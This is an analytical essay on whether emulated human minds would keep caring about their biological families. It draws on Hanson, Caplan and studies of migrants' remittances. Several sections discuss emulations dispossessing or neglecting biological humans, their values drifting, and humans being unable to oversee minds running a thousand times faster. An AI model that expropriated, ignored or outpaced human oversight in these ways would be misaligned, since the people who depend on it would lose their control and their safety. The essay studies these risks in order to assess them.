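# Would emulated minds stay attached to their biological relatives?

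## Emulations, copies and the argument from family ties

A whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Writers also call it an upload or an "em", and they call the biological person whose brain was scanned its original. Nobody has made an emulation of a human being. An accurate emulation of a woman with a husband, two children and an elderly father would start out remembering all four and, presumably, loving them.

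Some people who think about the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence put weight on an emulation's love for its biological family. Emulations could become numerous, fast and powerful, and biological humans could be at their mercy. A mind whose father is still alive has a reason to be careful with biological humans that a machine built from scratch lacks. Other writers expect this reason to disappear as emulations live through long stretches of time, multiply, and raise successors who never met the father. The two sides disagree about attachment, meaning lasting concern for a particular person, shown in feeling, contact and willingness to make sacrifices for them. There are no emulations to observe, so the nearest evidence, which applies to software minds only by inference, comes from people who moved far from their families and from the children and grandchildren they had in the new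 place.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method that works. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

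Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. The difference is just as large for family feeling. A diary-trained model could write the diarist's sister an affectionate letter, but the letter would only be evidence about the diary. An emulation's letter would come from the same brain processes that made the diarist phone her every Sunday. Ordinary chatbots are even less like emulations, since they learn from the writing of enormous numbers of people rather than from one person with a particular sister.

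How closely an emulation must copy the brain is an open question, and it matters a good deal for attachment. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for a brain emulation requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, different cell types, and operation at the timescale on which neurons fire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this standard does not appear to require the model to change with experience. An emulation that could not change might keep its original's love for a daughter but be unable to remember today's conversation with her.

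Giving an emulation the ability to learn creates another risk. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, an emulation with slightly wrong rules for updating its connections would probably stay coherent but diverge from the original. Like a person after long exposure to a drug, it would be recognisably similar, but with altered emotional regulation and personality. The evidence is indirect and comes from the effects of antidepressants, sleep loss and single gene variants on living brains. Still, it means that an engineering fault alone, without time or distance, could make an emulation stop caring about its family. The argument from family ties therefore assumes that engineers get the learning rules right.

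Emulated human minds are still a long way off. On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. In response to the playful demonstrations that followed, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

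### Copying, saving and speeding up

Once a mind is software, its owner or operator can do things to it that nobody can do to a brain. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the fullest account of what might follow. In its scenario, cheap emulations take over nearly all paid work.

A copy is an emulation made by duplicating the state of a running or saved emulation, including its memories. At first the two minds have the same memories and habits, so both remember a wedding, for example, equally well. Their experiences then diverge. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original a clan, but "copy clan" is clearer, since most members have no parents or children within it. He expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. In his scenario, "spurs" do much of the work. These copies start up for a task, often one that takes a subjective hour,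 and end or retire when it is done.

Saving an emulation means copying it and leaving the copy switched off. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive a copy at least once every five minutes of their subjective time. An operator could then reset a running emulation to an earlier saved copy, and everything it had lived through since the save would be lost, including any change in its feelings.

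Clock speed is how many times faster than a biological brain an emulation runs. Subjective time, the time that the emulation itself lives through, is objective time multiplied by clock speed:

subjective time = objective time × clock speed

In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says emulations would typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that rate an emulation would experience about two years and nine months in a calendar day, and a thousand years in a calendar year. Early emulations would probably be far slower. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation in real time would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, so thousandfold speeds would have to wait until hardware is much cheaper. The difference could matter to families, because an emulation running at human speed can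 at least hold an ordinary conversation.

### Inherited motives

80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a careers-advice organisation's profile that draws on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out the general case for thinking emulations safer than newly designed AI, which does not mention families. With many forms of advanced AI, it is unclear whether the system has goals or what they are. Somebody who emulates an entire human brain does not have to specify goals, because the emulation keeps those of the original person. People also have long practice at understanding other people, and might notice if an emulation was scheming. The Effective Altruism Forum post goes further and calls a true human emulation "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", meaning a generally capable artificial mind whose aims roughly suit humanity.

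80,000 Hours' own profile raises two doubts. Human motives include selfishness and cruelty, so inheriting them has drawbacks as well as benefits. It is also unclear whether those motives would survive in a digital environment that the profile describes as weird and alien. A shift in what a mind cares about as it accumulates experience is usually called drift. The Forum post raises the same concern, that an uploaded human would be very powerful and also "disconnected from humanity".

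Its main objection is to research that gets only part of the way to an emulation and so gives useful methods to the builders of other AI. But it also makes a point that bears on whether emulations would inherit human motives. If researchers cannot read some mechanism off the brain, they may be tempted to train a substitute until the whole system performs well, because finding components that work is much easier than finding the ones a human has. The result might pass for the original person for thirty seconds, then slowly diverge as the inhuman parts affect what it learns. Each gap that researchers fill this way makes it less certain that the emulation has human motives.

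Good motives would also not remove every danger. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risk depends on the order in which the underlying research arrives and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. Hanson's ems fear that their minds will be stolen and then enslaved or tortured. An emulation's devotion to its family would offer little protection if someone else controlled the machine it ran on.

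The claim about families is narrower than the claim about motives. An emulation might spare biological humans out of decency, respect for law or prudence, or because its father is one of them. Only the last reason depends on attachment to particular living people. An emulation of a kind orphan could be safe on the general argument without supporting the narrower one, and an emulation that loved its children fiercely could still be indifferent to everybody else.

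### Humans as the retirees of a new world

The best-known version of the narrower claim is Hanson's, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in full in his hostile review on Econlib (2016). Hanson reasons that biological humans begin the era owning everything from which the new economy grows. They can no longer earn wages, but as a group they could keep substantial wealth in land, shares, bonds and patents, which makes them something like pensioners. Hanson argues that workers today do not kill all the pensioners and take their property because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order that workers also rely on, and because workers have "many direct social ties" to retired people.

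Hanson acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since workers expect to retire one day but no em expects to become a biological human. He answers that ems will have retirees of their own, who are vulnerable in similar ways. A working em who let others rob the humans would presumably weaken a protection that it would later want. He concludes that ems may hold back from robbing humans if they depend on the same or closely connected institutions, and if they keep many direct ties to ordinary humans. Caplan objected that em generations would pass so quickly that even a small risk in each one would add up within a single human year. In an exchange also published on Econlib, Hanson replied that offering "a reasonable hope" is very different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which he expects to last a year or two.

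A childless pensioner with no living relatives is about as safe from expropriation today as one with six grandchildren, which suggests that institutions, rather than family ties, provide most of the protection. A defender of the family argument can reply that the institutions hold partly because nearly every voter has, or had, parents. Pensions might look different if no one had parents. No society has been in that position, but an economy of emulations could come close to it some way into its history.

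Family ties may directly protect very few people. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans. If, for illustration, three hundred originals each left behind fifty living relatives and close friends, that would be 15,000 people out of some eight billion, or about two in every million. The ties could still protect everyone else indirectly. An emulation's daughter needs farms, hospitals, neighbours and her own friends, so a catastrophe that killed humanity would kill or ruin her too. But it is easier to exempt a few people from confiscation than from extinction. An emulation that loved its daughter could vote to tax every biological human into poverty and send her an allowance. So even very strong family ties seem to protect humans better against extermination than against dispossession.

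Hanson's own sketch of daily life gives ems little opportunity to maintain ties with their biological relatives. His humans live far from the em cities, on the margins of a society whose members work most of their waking hours. Ems feel "gratitude, but not respect" towards them. Gratitude towards a whole class of people who once made your existence possible is much cooler than attachment, and it does not oblige an em to keep in touch with any of them.

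### Four kinds of emulation, four kinds of separation

Whether an emulation would stay attached to its biological relatives depends heavily on the kind of emulation, and writers often use "ems" for several quite different kinds of mind.

The simplest case is a single emulation that lives for a very long time. It is scanned as an adult and runs without a break for subjective decades or centuries, without being copied. It resembles a first-generation migrant, who leaves home with a full set of memories and then lives a different life, although no migrant has ever been away for three hundred years. Hanson doubts that a mind could stay useful that long. He thinks brains grow inflexible with experience, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire to a slower speed.

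Copies that remember the family are a different matter. If an operator duplicated an emulated father a thousand times, each copy would remember teaching the same daughter to ride a bicycle and would, at that moment, love her exactly as the others did. She would not have time for them all. Neither migrant families nor anything else in human life offers a precedent. Even identical twins, who share genes and an upbringing, have separate memories. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so there might be no biological father left to settle who counts as the real one. The copies would still love her, but they would have no custom to tell each of them how to act on that love.

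A distant copy is an emulation separated from the original by many subjective years and many copyings. It still remembers the family, so it resembles a first-generation migrant who left an extremely long time ago. People tend to picture it as a migrant's grandchild because so many steps separate it from the original, but the grandchild never knew the village. Copying erases nothing, however often an operator repeats it, so any fading of attachment would have to come from the years lived between copyings or from somebody's choice of which minds to duplicate. That choice could matter a great deal. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that fast and cheap replication might make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again.

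An emulation could also grow up as software, with no memory of living human family. A girl scanned at fifteen is not such a case, because she remembers her parents. Hanson expects emulated children to be rare, though he also expects a social divide between emulations who remember the human era and those who do not. If the emulations who raise such a child remember their own biological relatives and talk about them, the child resembles a second-generation migrant who hears about an aunt abroad. If nobody in the household remembers any, the child is closer to the third generation. Evidence on migrants' descendants bears most directly on this child, who could come to care about living humans only through what others passed on.

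How common each of these cases is would change over time. In Hanson's economy, most minds are copies with a subjective age of fifty or more, and a clan would have members of very different ages. At a thousand times human speed, a copy line that ran without pause would live through about eighty subjective years in the first calendar month after the scan, while the daughter aged thirty days.

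## How clock speed stretches the separation from living relatives

A daughter might hardly notice going thirty days without seeing her emulated father, but if he ran at a thousand times human speed, he would live through about 82 years in that time. His place in her life depends first on his clock speed, and only then on his character and feelings. Plausible speeds vary so widely that a weekly visit could be routine for him or happen once in a generation.

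### Speeds of 1, 10 and 1,000

The emulation would live through some ordinary family events like this:

| In the daughter's life | At speed 1 | At speed 10 | At speed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute's pause | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| An hour's call, heard in full | 1 hour | 10 hours | 42 days |
| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| One day | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years |
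| A week between visits | 1 week | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| A year between birthdays | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |

An emulation running at speed 1 experiences time at the same rate as its family. At speed 10, contact is awkward but recognisable. A daughter who visits every week sees her emulated father about five times in each of his subjective years, which is as often as many people with busy jobs see a parent. Her hour of talk takes ten of his hours, so he would have to slow down or do something else between her sentences.

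At speed 1,000 ordinary contact breaks down. At a normal speaking pace, the daughter's words would arrive about seven minutes apart. A voice pitched at 200 vibrations a second would reach him at one vibration every five seconds, far too slow to hear. No emulation would actually listen that way, so the 42 days in the table only measure the mismatch. If he watched his daughter reach for a cup, she would look almost still. In a recorded talk about his book, Hanson describes a fast emulation as living in "a world of granite and rock", where almost nothing seems able to change.

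An hour of contact a week takes up the same share of an emulation's life at every speed, one part in 168, but the gaps between calls last longer for the emulation the faster it runs. Hanson puts the career of a working emulation at perhaps a subjective century, which takes about 36 days at a thousand times human speed. A daughter who called every week would reach her father about five times in his career.

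On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects emulations who often talk to humans to run near human speed. In a 1994 article in the magazine Extropy, he argued that the first uploads would mostly have biological co-workers, so running them much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware. Contact with relatives would therefore probably be easiest at the start, when the emulations' memories of home would also be freshest.

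Emulations would later face pressure from work to speed up. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month, so a slow emulation's job would change beyond recognition before its career was over. A very fast emulation would notice signal delays unless its colleagues were physically close. Hanson guesses a speed of a thousand times human as a compromise between these two problems, without taking family life into account.

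### Slowing down, sending a copy, writing letters

The emulation's simplest remedy is to slow down when the daughter visits. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour at human speed would cost about a thousandth of the usual hardware rent. He adds that a longer change of speed might require moving to different hardware, and the switching costs could be substantial.

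The larger problem is the time the emulation misses with its colleagues, who live through 42 days while it talks to a relative for an hour. A weekly call would take it away for six weeks in every nineteen years of its colleagues' time, which an employer could probably accept. Longer visits would be harder to accommodate. Its colleagues would live through five and a half years during a weekend with the family, and thirty-eight during a two-week holiday. An emulation that spent a week beside its dying father would return to colleagues who had lived nineteen years without it.

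Slowing down for visits also does not shorten the subjective time between them. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have to visit the daughter every 43 minutes to see her once in each subjective month. If each visit lasted an hour at human speed, its colleagues would go six weeks without it for every month they spent with it. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the next, and to do most of their socialising within their work teams. An emulation that kept slowing to human speed would therefore miss much of its social life. Hanson also lists the cultures of other speeds among the exotic places an emulation might travel to, and its human family would live in one of them.

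A fast emulation could close the gap completely by keeping one copy permanently at human speed, and the daughter would then have a father she could reach by phone. The copy would add about a tenth of one per cent to the fast emulation's own running costs, so even a worker on near-subsistence wages could probably afford it.

But the copy and the fast emulation would soon diverge, and the fast emulation would not remember what the copy heard at the daughter's table. Hanson's scenario treats emulations as black boxes that nobody can edit. When asked about merging copies, he said it would probably add together the inflexibility each mind had built up, so workers would mostly avoid it until retirement.

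The copy that stayed attached would then have the least influence. Hanson expects bosses and rulers to run fast. He thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly, but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. If votes were weighted by speed, the copy that knew the daughter would have a thousandth of the voting power of the copy that had not seen her for centuries of its own time.

A cheaper option is to make a copy that runs only for the call, but the original then wouldn't remember it. Hanson points out that people get annoyed when someone forgets what they said. His solution is to copy whole teams together, so that everyone in a conversation starts and ends at the same time. That wouldn't work with a biological daughter, who can't be copied.

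*Book Review* (Alexander, 2016), an essay on *The Age of Em*, imagines the opposite solution. Two emulations fall in love, but his new job runs at 10,000 times human speed and hers at 100, so they can't keep normal company. She gives him her source code, and when he is lonely he pays to run a fast copy of her. An emulated father could do the same only if his daughter had herself scanned, which early on would probably destroy her brain. If a later method spared it, he would have an emulated daughter who could keep pace with him, and less reason to wait for his biological one.

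That leaves recorded messages, which are cheap and which each side can play at its own speed. A commenter on Overcoming Bias predicted that emulations of different speeds would come to rely on them, much as people now text instead of phoning. Another compared the faster side's experience to chess by mail, "with a reply every week or two". An emulated father running at a thousand times human speed would wait that long if his living daughter replied within ten or twenty minutes. If she left the message until morning, he would wait most of a year.

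A biological daughter's time would limit her contact with an emulated father. If he ran about 1,000 times faster than she did and wrote once in each of his subjective weeks, she would receive a letter every ten minutes, or 144 a day. If she read one a day, she would be sampling his life at intervals of nearly three years, and her replies would concern things he had half forgotten. She would also have little to report, because only ten minutes would pass for her between his letters.

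### Whether the relatives would still be alive

These separations are long only by the emulation's clock. An emulation could contact its daughter after eight hundred years of its own time and find her still living in the same flat. Hanson told MIT IDE that the era of emulations might last a year or two. Worldwide, fewer than one person in a hundred dies in an ordinary year, so barring a catastrophe, nearly all the emulations' relatives would be alive when the era ended. Even an eighty-year-old father would have a good chance of surviving it.

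The estimate relies on Hanson's rule of thumb that past economic eras each lasted a similar number of doublings. He is unwilling to project the next era beyond about twenty, which would take twenty months at one doubling a month. Caplan, the book's hostile reviewer, thinks the world economy will never double even once a year. Even at that rate, twenty doublings would take twenty years, and the elderly father would almost certainly be dead.

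If the economy grew more slowly, emulations would probably run more slowly. Hanson's guess of a thousand times human speed goes with an economy that doubles every month, which such an emulation would experience as roughly a century. If the economy doubled every year, the same reasoning suggests a speed nearer a hundred times human. A weekly visit would then come every two subjective years instead of every nineteen. So on Hanson's assumptions the emulation has living relatives it almost never sees, while with slower growth it sees them more often and then loses them.

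### Caplan's compounding risk

Caplan's main objection to the hope that emulations would treat humans like pensioners uses the same arithmetic. His review on Econlib supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. He puts the resulting chance at around 40% per human year. The calculation behind such a figure is

chance of at least one expropriation = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

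where r is the risk in each generation and n the number of generations. With r at 0.5%, a hundred generations give 39%, so Caplan must have had about a hundred in mind. At a thousand times human speed, though, a year holds a thousand subjective years, which is only 33 generations of thirty years. The result is then about 15%. If a generation is instead one of Hanson's century-long careers, the year holds ten of them and the risk is about 5%. Over a two-year era the thirty-year version comes to 28%.

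These corrections are smaller than they look. Fifteen per cent a year is a dreadful figure for people who live on what they own and cannot earn a wage. But generations may work differently for emulated minds. Human generations matter to politics because the old die and the young grow up without their memories. Copying causes no such break. An operator could replace a tired worker with a copy saved in its first week, and the copy's memories of its family would be recent. Society may therefore forget less often than the number of subjective years suggests.

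Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risk is constant and independent in each generation. Suppose instead that emulations have a 10% chance of forming a predatory society, with a 5% risk of expropriation in every generation, and a 90% chance of forming a peaceful one that never expropriates anyone. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%. But the total after a hundred generations is about 10%, compared with 39% by Caplan's method, because a peaceful society stays peaceful however long it lasts. Any lasting uncertainty like this lowers the total for a given starting risk. Part of what looks like a risk in each generation may be a single risk about which kind of society forms at the start.

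A rising risk has the opposite effect, and Caplan expects it to rise. In a later summary on Econlib, he argues that within a few generations emulations would have "a radically separate identity and social network", making ugly conflict between groups more likely. Emulations would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. If the risk started at 0.5% and doubled every ten generations, the total would reach 38% after 33 generations, almost exactly his original figure.

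The arithmetic of contact supports his claim about the social network. If an emulation ran at a thousand times human speed, its friends, colleagues and enemies would almost inevitably all become emulations, and the change would take days rather than centuries.

Other factors lower the risk. Hanson expects humans' share of wealth to fall even as their total wealth grows, so emulations would have relatively less to gain by taking it. Alexander notes that rich emulations might oppose confiscation for fear of being next. Emulation retirees, who would share humans' vulnerability, would be rare in the first weeks but numerous after a few months. If the risk halved every ten generations, the total over the 33 generations would be about 9%, compared with 38% if it doubled. Nobody knows which assumption is right, and most of the disagreement falls between those two figures.

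Hanson did not dispute the 0.5% or the multiplication. In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, he stood by his "reasonable hope", which he thought he would have been remiss not to mention, and said he could offer few guarantees. Caplan replied on Econlib, "Never mind 'guarantees'", and asked whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's reply is a fair defence of what the book claimed, but it doesn't show that the hope is reasonable at a thousand times human speed, which was Caplan's question.

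Caplan does not expect the disaster. He thinks employers would copy only docile, robot-like people, who would pose no serious threat even in the long run, and his 40% applies only if emulations are psychologically like ordinary humans. Hanson answers that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers but still similar enough for comparisons with humans to hold. The argument from family ties depends on emulations being human enough to go on loving a daughter, but Caplan thinks emulations that human would be the dangerous ones.

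### Losing a restraint and gaining a motive

Even if speed did wear away an emulation's love for its family, that would only remove a reason not to harm humans, and deliberate harm also requires a motive. Most people feel nothing in particular for the residents of a town they have never visited, but that doesn't lead them to loot it. In Caplan's prediction, the separate network removes the restraint and the wealth of idle humans supplies the motive. His 0.5% covers both, with no breakdown between them.

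Hanson's talk describes resentment as a motive unrelated to forgetting. Large parts of the world might try to stop emulations from coming into existence, and those that came into existence anyway might feel resentment rather than gratitude. Such an emulation could still adore its daughter but might hate the government she voted for.

Provocations of this kind would mostly occur at human speed. A parliament that needs six months to pass a law could pass only a few in a two-year era, however many centuries the emulations experienced. Caplan's compounding has more force for quarrels among emulations over what to do with the humans, because those would run at emulation speed. Assigning a single risk to each generation ignores this difference.

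Indifference is also dangerous, even without a conspiracy. Hanson observes that people who killed off nature would probably die with it, while emulations know that they would not, so they would be less eager to protect it. An emulation that had stopped thinking about its daughter might leave breathable air and working farms out of its plans. At a thousand times human speed, a project that took ten years of its builders' time would be finished in under four calendar days, before most people living nearby knew where to object.

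Ownership would not necessarily help humans react in time. Caplan points out that humans would ultimately be in charge in Hanson's scenario, much as shareholders are today. But if they met once a year, their managers would work for a thousand subjective years between meetings.

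## How migrants' own ties to relatives change over the years

First-generation migrants are the closest human counterpart to a single long-lived emulation, and social scientists can count their phone calls, visits and money transfers to relatives. These counts measure what migrants do and are only indirect evidence of what they feel. Most of the counts fall over the years. The reasons for the decline matter more here than its size, because some of them would not apply to an emulation.

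### Calls, visits and money in one American survey

In the summer of 2006 the Pew Hispanic Center, an American research organisation, interviewed 2,000 Hispanic adults by telephone, 1,429 of them born abroad. The sociologist Roger Waldinger (2007), in *Between Here and There*, used their answers to measure three kinds of contact with the country of origin: sending money to relatives, phoning someone at least once a week, and having visited within the past two years. Only 9% of the immigrants did all three, and 28% did none. People who had lived in the United States for a long time differed sharply from newcomers:

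| | In the US for up to 10 years | In the US for 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Phone at least once a week | 62% | 19% |
| Send money to relatives | 63% | 33–36% |
| Do none of the three activities | 17% | 43% |
| Call their country of birth their "real homeland" | 69% | 32% |

(Waldinger reports 36% in one place and 33% in another for money sent by the longest-settled group.)

Visits followed a different pattern. Among people who had been in the country for ten years or less, 21% had gone back within the past two years, compared with 48% of those settled for twenty to twenty-nine years. A trip required money and a way to re-enter the United States, and about half of Mexican immigrants had no legal permission to be there, so a visit home could mean a difficult and expensive journey back. Of the immigrants who had become citizens, 81% had gone home at least once, compared with 57% of those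 who had not. Newcomers presumably missed their families at least as much as long-settled migrants did, even though fewer of them had visited recently. An emulation's contact with its relatives could also depend on permission, if the owner of its hardware decided when it could slow down for a call.

Only about 16% of immigrants neither phoned anyone in their native country nor had visited in the past five years. Soehl and Waldinger analysed the same survey in *Making the Connection* and found that most migrants keep some tie to home, a minority sever theirs, and a smaller minority stay in intense contact.

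### Why newcomers and old-timers are hard to compare

The table compares people who arrived around 2000 with different people who arrived before 1977, and the two groups may never have been alike. Waldinger points out that Cubans made up an outsized share of the longest-settled group. When he wrote, American law allowed Cuban immigrants one family visit every three years and capped the money they could send. Only 9% of them phoned Cuba weekly then. Many of the earliest Cuban arrivals had also fled a government they detested. Some of the apparent weakening of ties in the right-hand column may therefore come from people who already phoned just as rarely in 1980.

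Among immigrants who were neither Mexican nor Cuban, the share doing all three activities held steady with length of residence and rose slightly among the most settled. These are small numbers of people, but fading ties don't look like a general rule.

Return migration distorts the comparison too. Steinhardt, in a paper on emigration from Germany, cites evidence that between 20% and 50% of immigrants to wealthy countries leave within five years, most of them for home. Suppose 100 people arrive and 60 phone their families every week. Those who miss their families most are more likely to go back, so suppose 35 people leave, including 30 of the weekly callers. Of the 65 people who remain, 30 call weekly, so the share has dropped from 60% to 46% although nobody has phoned less.

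How much property ownership back home seems to decline over time can depend on the comparison used. In the 2006 survey, 39% of the newest arrivals owned some, compared with 4% of the long-established. *An Argument for Asking about Transnational Assets in Surveys* (Ventura, 2025) found that about 37% of first-generation Latinos surveyed online in 2021 and 2022 owned land or a home in their country of origin. The sample included Puerto Ricans and people who had volunteered for survey panels, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, 37% for immigrants of all lengths of stay combined is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone sells their property within a few decades.

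### The debate over remittance decay

Economists have debated this mostly in terms of remittances, the money migrants send home. The "remittance decay" hypothesis holds that transfers rise in the early years, as migrants get established, and later decline. *An Empirical Analysis of the Time Pattern of Remittances and Tongan Migrants* (Gounder, 2018) found this pattern among 309 Tongan households in New Zealand, with a peak after about seventeen years. *The time pattern of remittances and the decay hypothesis* (Makina and Masenge) found it among people who moved to South Africa between 1979 and 2007, with a peak after about eight years. Curves like these come from comparing migrants with different lengths of stay, so the problems of cohort differences and return migration apply to them as well.

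Remittances follow different patterns over time in other data. Czaika and Spray, in *Drivers and dynamics of internal and international remittances*, used an Indian national survey from 2007–08 and found that money sent within a household rises and falls twice as the absence lengthens. Piotrowski and Strzelecki, in *Remittance Decay among Polish Emigrants in the UK, Germany, Netherlands and Ireland*, used data from 2008 to 2018 and a statistical model that separated the effect of time abroad from the effects of arrival cohort and calendar year. They found decay in Germany and the United Kingdom, mixed results in Ireland and none in the Netherlands, even though the migrants all came from one country in roughly one period. They suggest that the history of each migration stream matters, such as how long it has been running and whether most people arrived within a short window.

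Studies that follow the same people over time avoid the worst of the cohort problem. Several use the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households repeatedly. Bettin and Lucchetti, in *Steady streams and sudden bursts*, found that sending money one year makes a migrant more likely to send it the next, over and above any lasting trait such as generosity. Dustmann and Mestres (2010), in *Remittances and temporary migration*, found that when a household changed its plans about going home, the money it sent changed a great deal. *Intertemporal remittance behaviour by immigrants in Germany*, which covers migrants from 84 countries, also supports the idea that people who mean to return send money on a different schedule from people who mean to stay. Some of what looks like fading concern for relatives may therefore be a change in plans about going home. For example, a man who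 no longer plans to retire to his village has no more reason to pay for a house there, even if he still cares about his brother.

The longest run of data, in *Remembrances of things past* (Limani and Arcand, 2023), covers households that receive money from migrants. The paper links five surveys of the Indian state of Kerala to follow 242 households from 1998 to 2018. The money they received peaked when the household head was between 55 and 60, and again between 70 and 75. Limani and Arcand read the earlier peak as a child, typically the eldest son, repaying what his migration had cost the family, and the later one as support in old age. In their data, household heads were about 28 when their first child was born, and migrants left at about 28 on average. An eldest son who left at that age would have been away for some fourteen to nineteen years at the later peak. A simple decay curve would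 predict that his interest was fading by then, but he was sending more to parents who had grown old. That would also help to explain an M-shaped pattern, in which remittances peak twice.

Limani and Arcand add that many correlations found in data from a single date disappear or reverse once they account for lasting differences between households. This is a good reason to doubt that transfers fall as steeply as in the 2006 table. But the Kerala panel is small and measures what families received, so it can't show how much an individual migrant's transfers fall with time.

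### How Waldinger thinks ties come apart

In *Foreign Detachment* (2014), Waldinger explains how migration first strengthens family ties and later loosens them. Families often send one member to a rich country as a joint plan for survival, and the migrant sends money home. The relatives may have paid for the journey, and they help when the migrant gets into trouble, which gives the migrant more reason to look after them. Family members tend to leave one at a time, with a spouse and children following later, so for years the migrant still has someone important at home.

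As migrants settle in, they can do more for their relatives, because a better job and secure legal status let them send more money and visit home more often. This is the rising part of the decay curve, and it is why Waldinger rejects the view that ties weaken steadily from the day migrants leave.

The same success then changes the relationship. A migrant learns a new country in small steps that take little effort, each making the next easier, and ends up with wants and habits that no longer fit life at home. Relatives come to depend on the migrant more than the migrant depends on them. The quarrels that follow are hard to settle by phone. To a migrant who hides how hard life abroad is, the relatives' demands seem endless, and when the relatives get less than they asked for, the migrant seems cold to them.

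Close relatives keep moving to join the migrant. At some point more of the family lives in the new country than in the old one, and the migrant has less reason to call or visit. Rent, school and work in the new country also take a growing share of the migrant's income. Migrants with ageing parents often keep calling and sending money long after they have settled. Waldinger says little about what happens when the parents die, but a parent's death would remove one of the last strong reasons to stay in touch.

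This account is a synthesis, and one survey taken at one date can't confirm the order of events, though it does support some parts of the account. In the survey, no immigrant who arrived before the age of twelve did all three activities. Immigrants with a child still living in the home country were almost twice as likely as the average immigrant to do all three, and this factor had the strongest effect after Waldinger adjusted for the others. Soehl and Waldinger also found that contact depends heavily on where a migrant's key relatives live.

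### Less love, or fewer people to call?

A man whose wife and mother have joined him in Los Angeles stops phoning Guadalajara. He may love them as much as before, but in a table of weekly calls he looks the same as a man who has stopped caring. Waldinger's measures don't cover affection for particular people, so nobody can use them to separate neatly how much of the decline comes from relatives moving and how much from fading affection.

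Having no one left to call explains little of the decline in contact. Only 4% of the immigrants said they had no family or friends left in their native country, while another 19% never or almost never called anyone. But the person left to call may be a cousin, and migrants don't usually call cousins every week. The effect of having left a child behind suggests that contact falls mainly when migrants lose the one or two people they would have called regularly.

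The share of migrants who call relatives weekly falls from 62% among the newest arrivals to about a third among those who have stayed at least a decade. Deaths cannot explain the early part of this drop. Someone who left at 25, when their parents were 50, would have parents of 65 after fifteen years, and in most cases both would still be alive. The early drop could happen because relatives join the migrant, because the most attached migrants return home, or because affection fades. Deaths must play a growing part later on.

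Money is an even less reliable guide to feeling. Limani and Arcand cite an experiment by Antoniades and colleagues, who measured the generosity of 105 married workers from Kerala in Qatar by how much they shared in a simple game. A man's generosity was unrelated to how much he sent home in a year, except among the 46 men who had a loan to repay. Limani and Arcand's own figures also suggest self-interest, since each additional male heir made a household 8% to 31% more likely to receive money, presumably because the sons were competing for the inheritance. The game didn't measure how much the men loved their wives, but both findings show that transfers can continue for reasons that have little to do with affection, and so can presumably stop for such reasons.

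The movement of close relatives is the better supported explanation for most of the decline. Some ties may also have cooled, especially where money has caused resentment. Feelings about the country itself did change in the survey, where the share of immigrants calling their birthplace their real homeland falls by more than half. Yet 94% described themselves as nationals of their native land, and this share was the same however long they had been away.

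### The same steps for an emulation

A fast emulation's parents would almost certainly still be alive at the stage when many migrants' parents have died. If migrants' ties decline mostly because relatives die or leave, the emulation should keep its ties better than migrants do, at least while its relatives remain biological and within reach.

Migrants' ties often revive when somebody at home is in difficulty. In Kerala, the money migrants sent home rose again as their parents aged, and Ventura and Garcia (2023) found that immigrants in the United States increased their pooled giving during the Covid-19 pandemic because relatives still needed help. A very fast emulation would have far fewer of these occasions in each year of its own life, because its living relatives would seem to age so slowly. Suppose it had fifty relatives and close friends, each with one serious crisis every ten years.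 It would hear of five crises in a calendar year, which at a thousand times human speed is one every two hundred subjective years. At ten times human speed it would hear of one every two subjective years, which is not so different from an ordinary large family.

An emulation's relatives could also follow it by having themselves scanned. Among migrants, having relatives follow is probably the kindest way to lose contact with home, since the family is together again. It would be good for the emulation too, but not for the biological humans who were counting on its loyalty, because each scanned relative would give it one fewer reason to care what happened outside. The relatives left would be those who refused a scan or could not get one. If those closest to the emulation tended to be scanned first, its remaining ties outside would be to more distant relatives, such as cousins.

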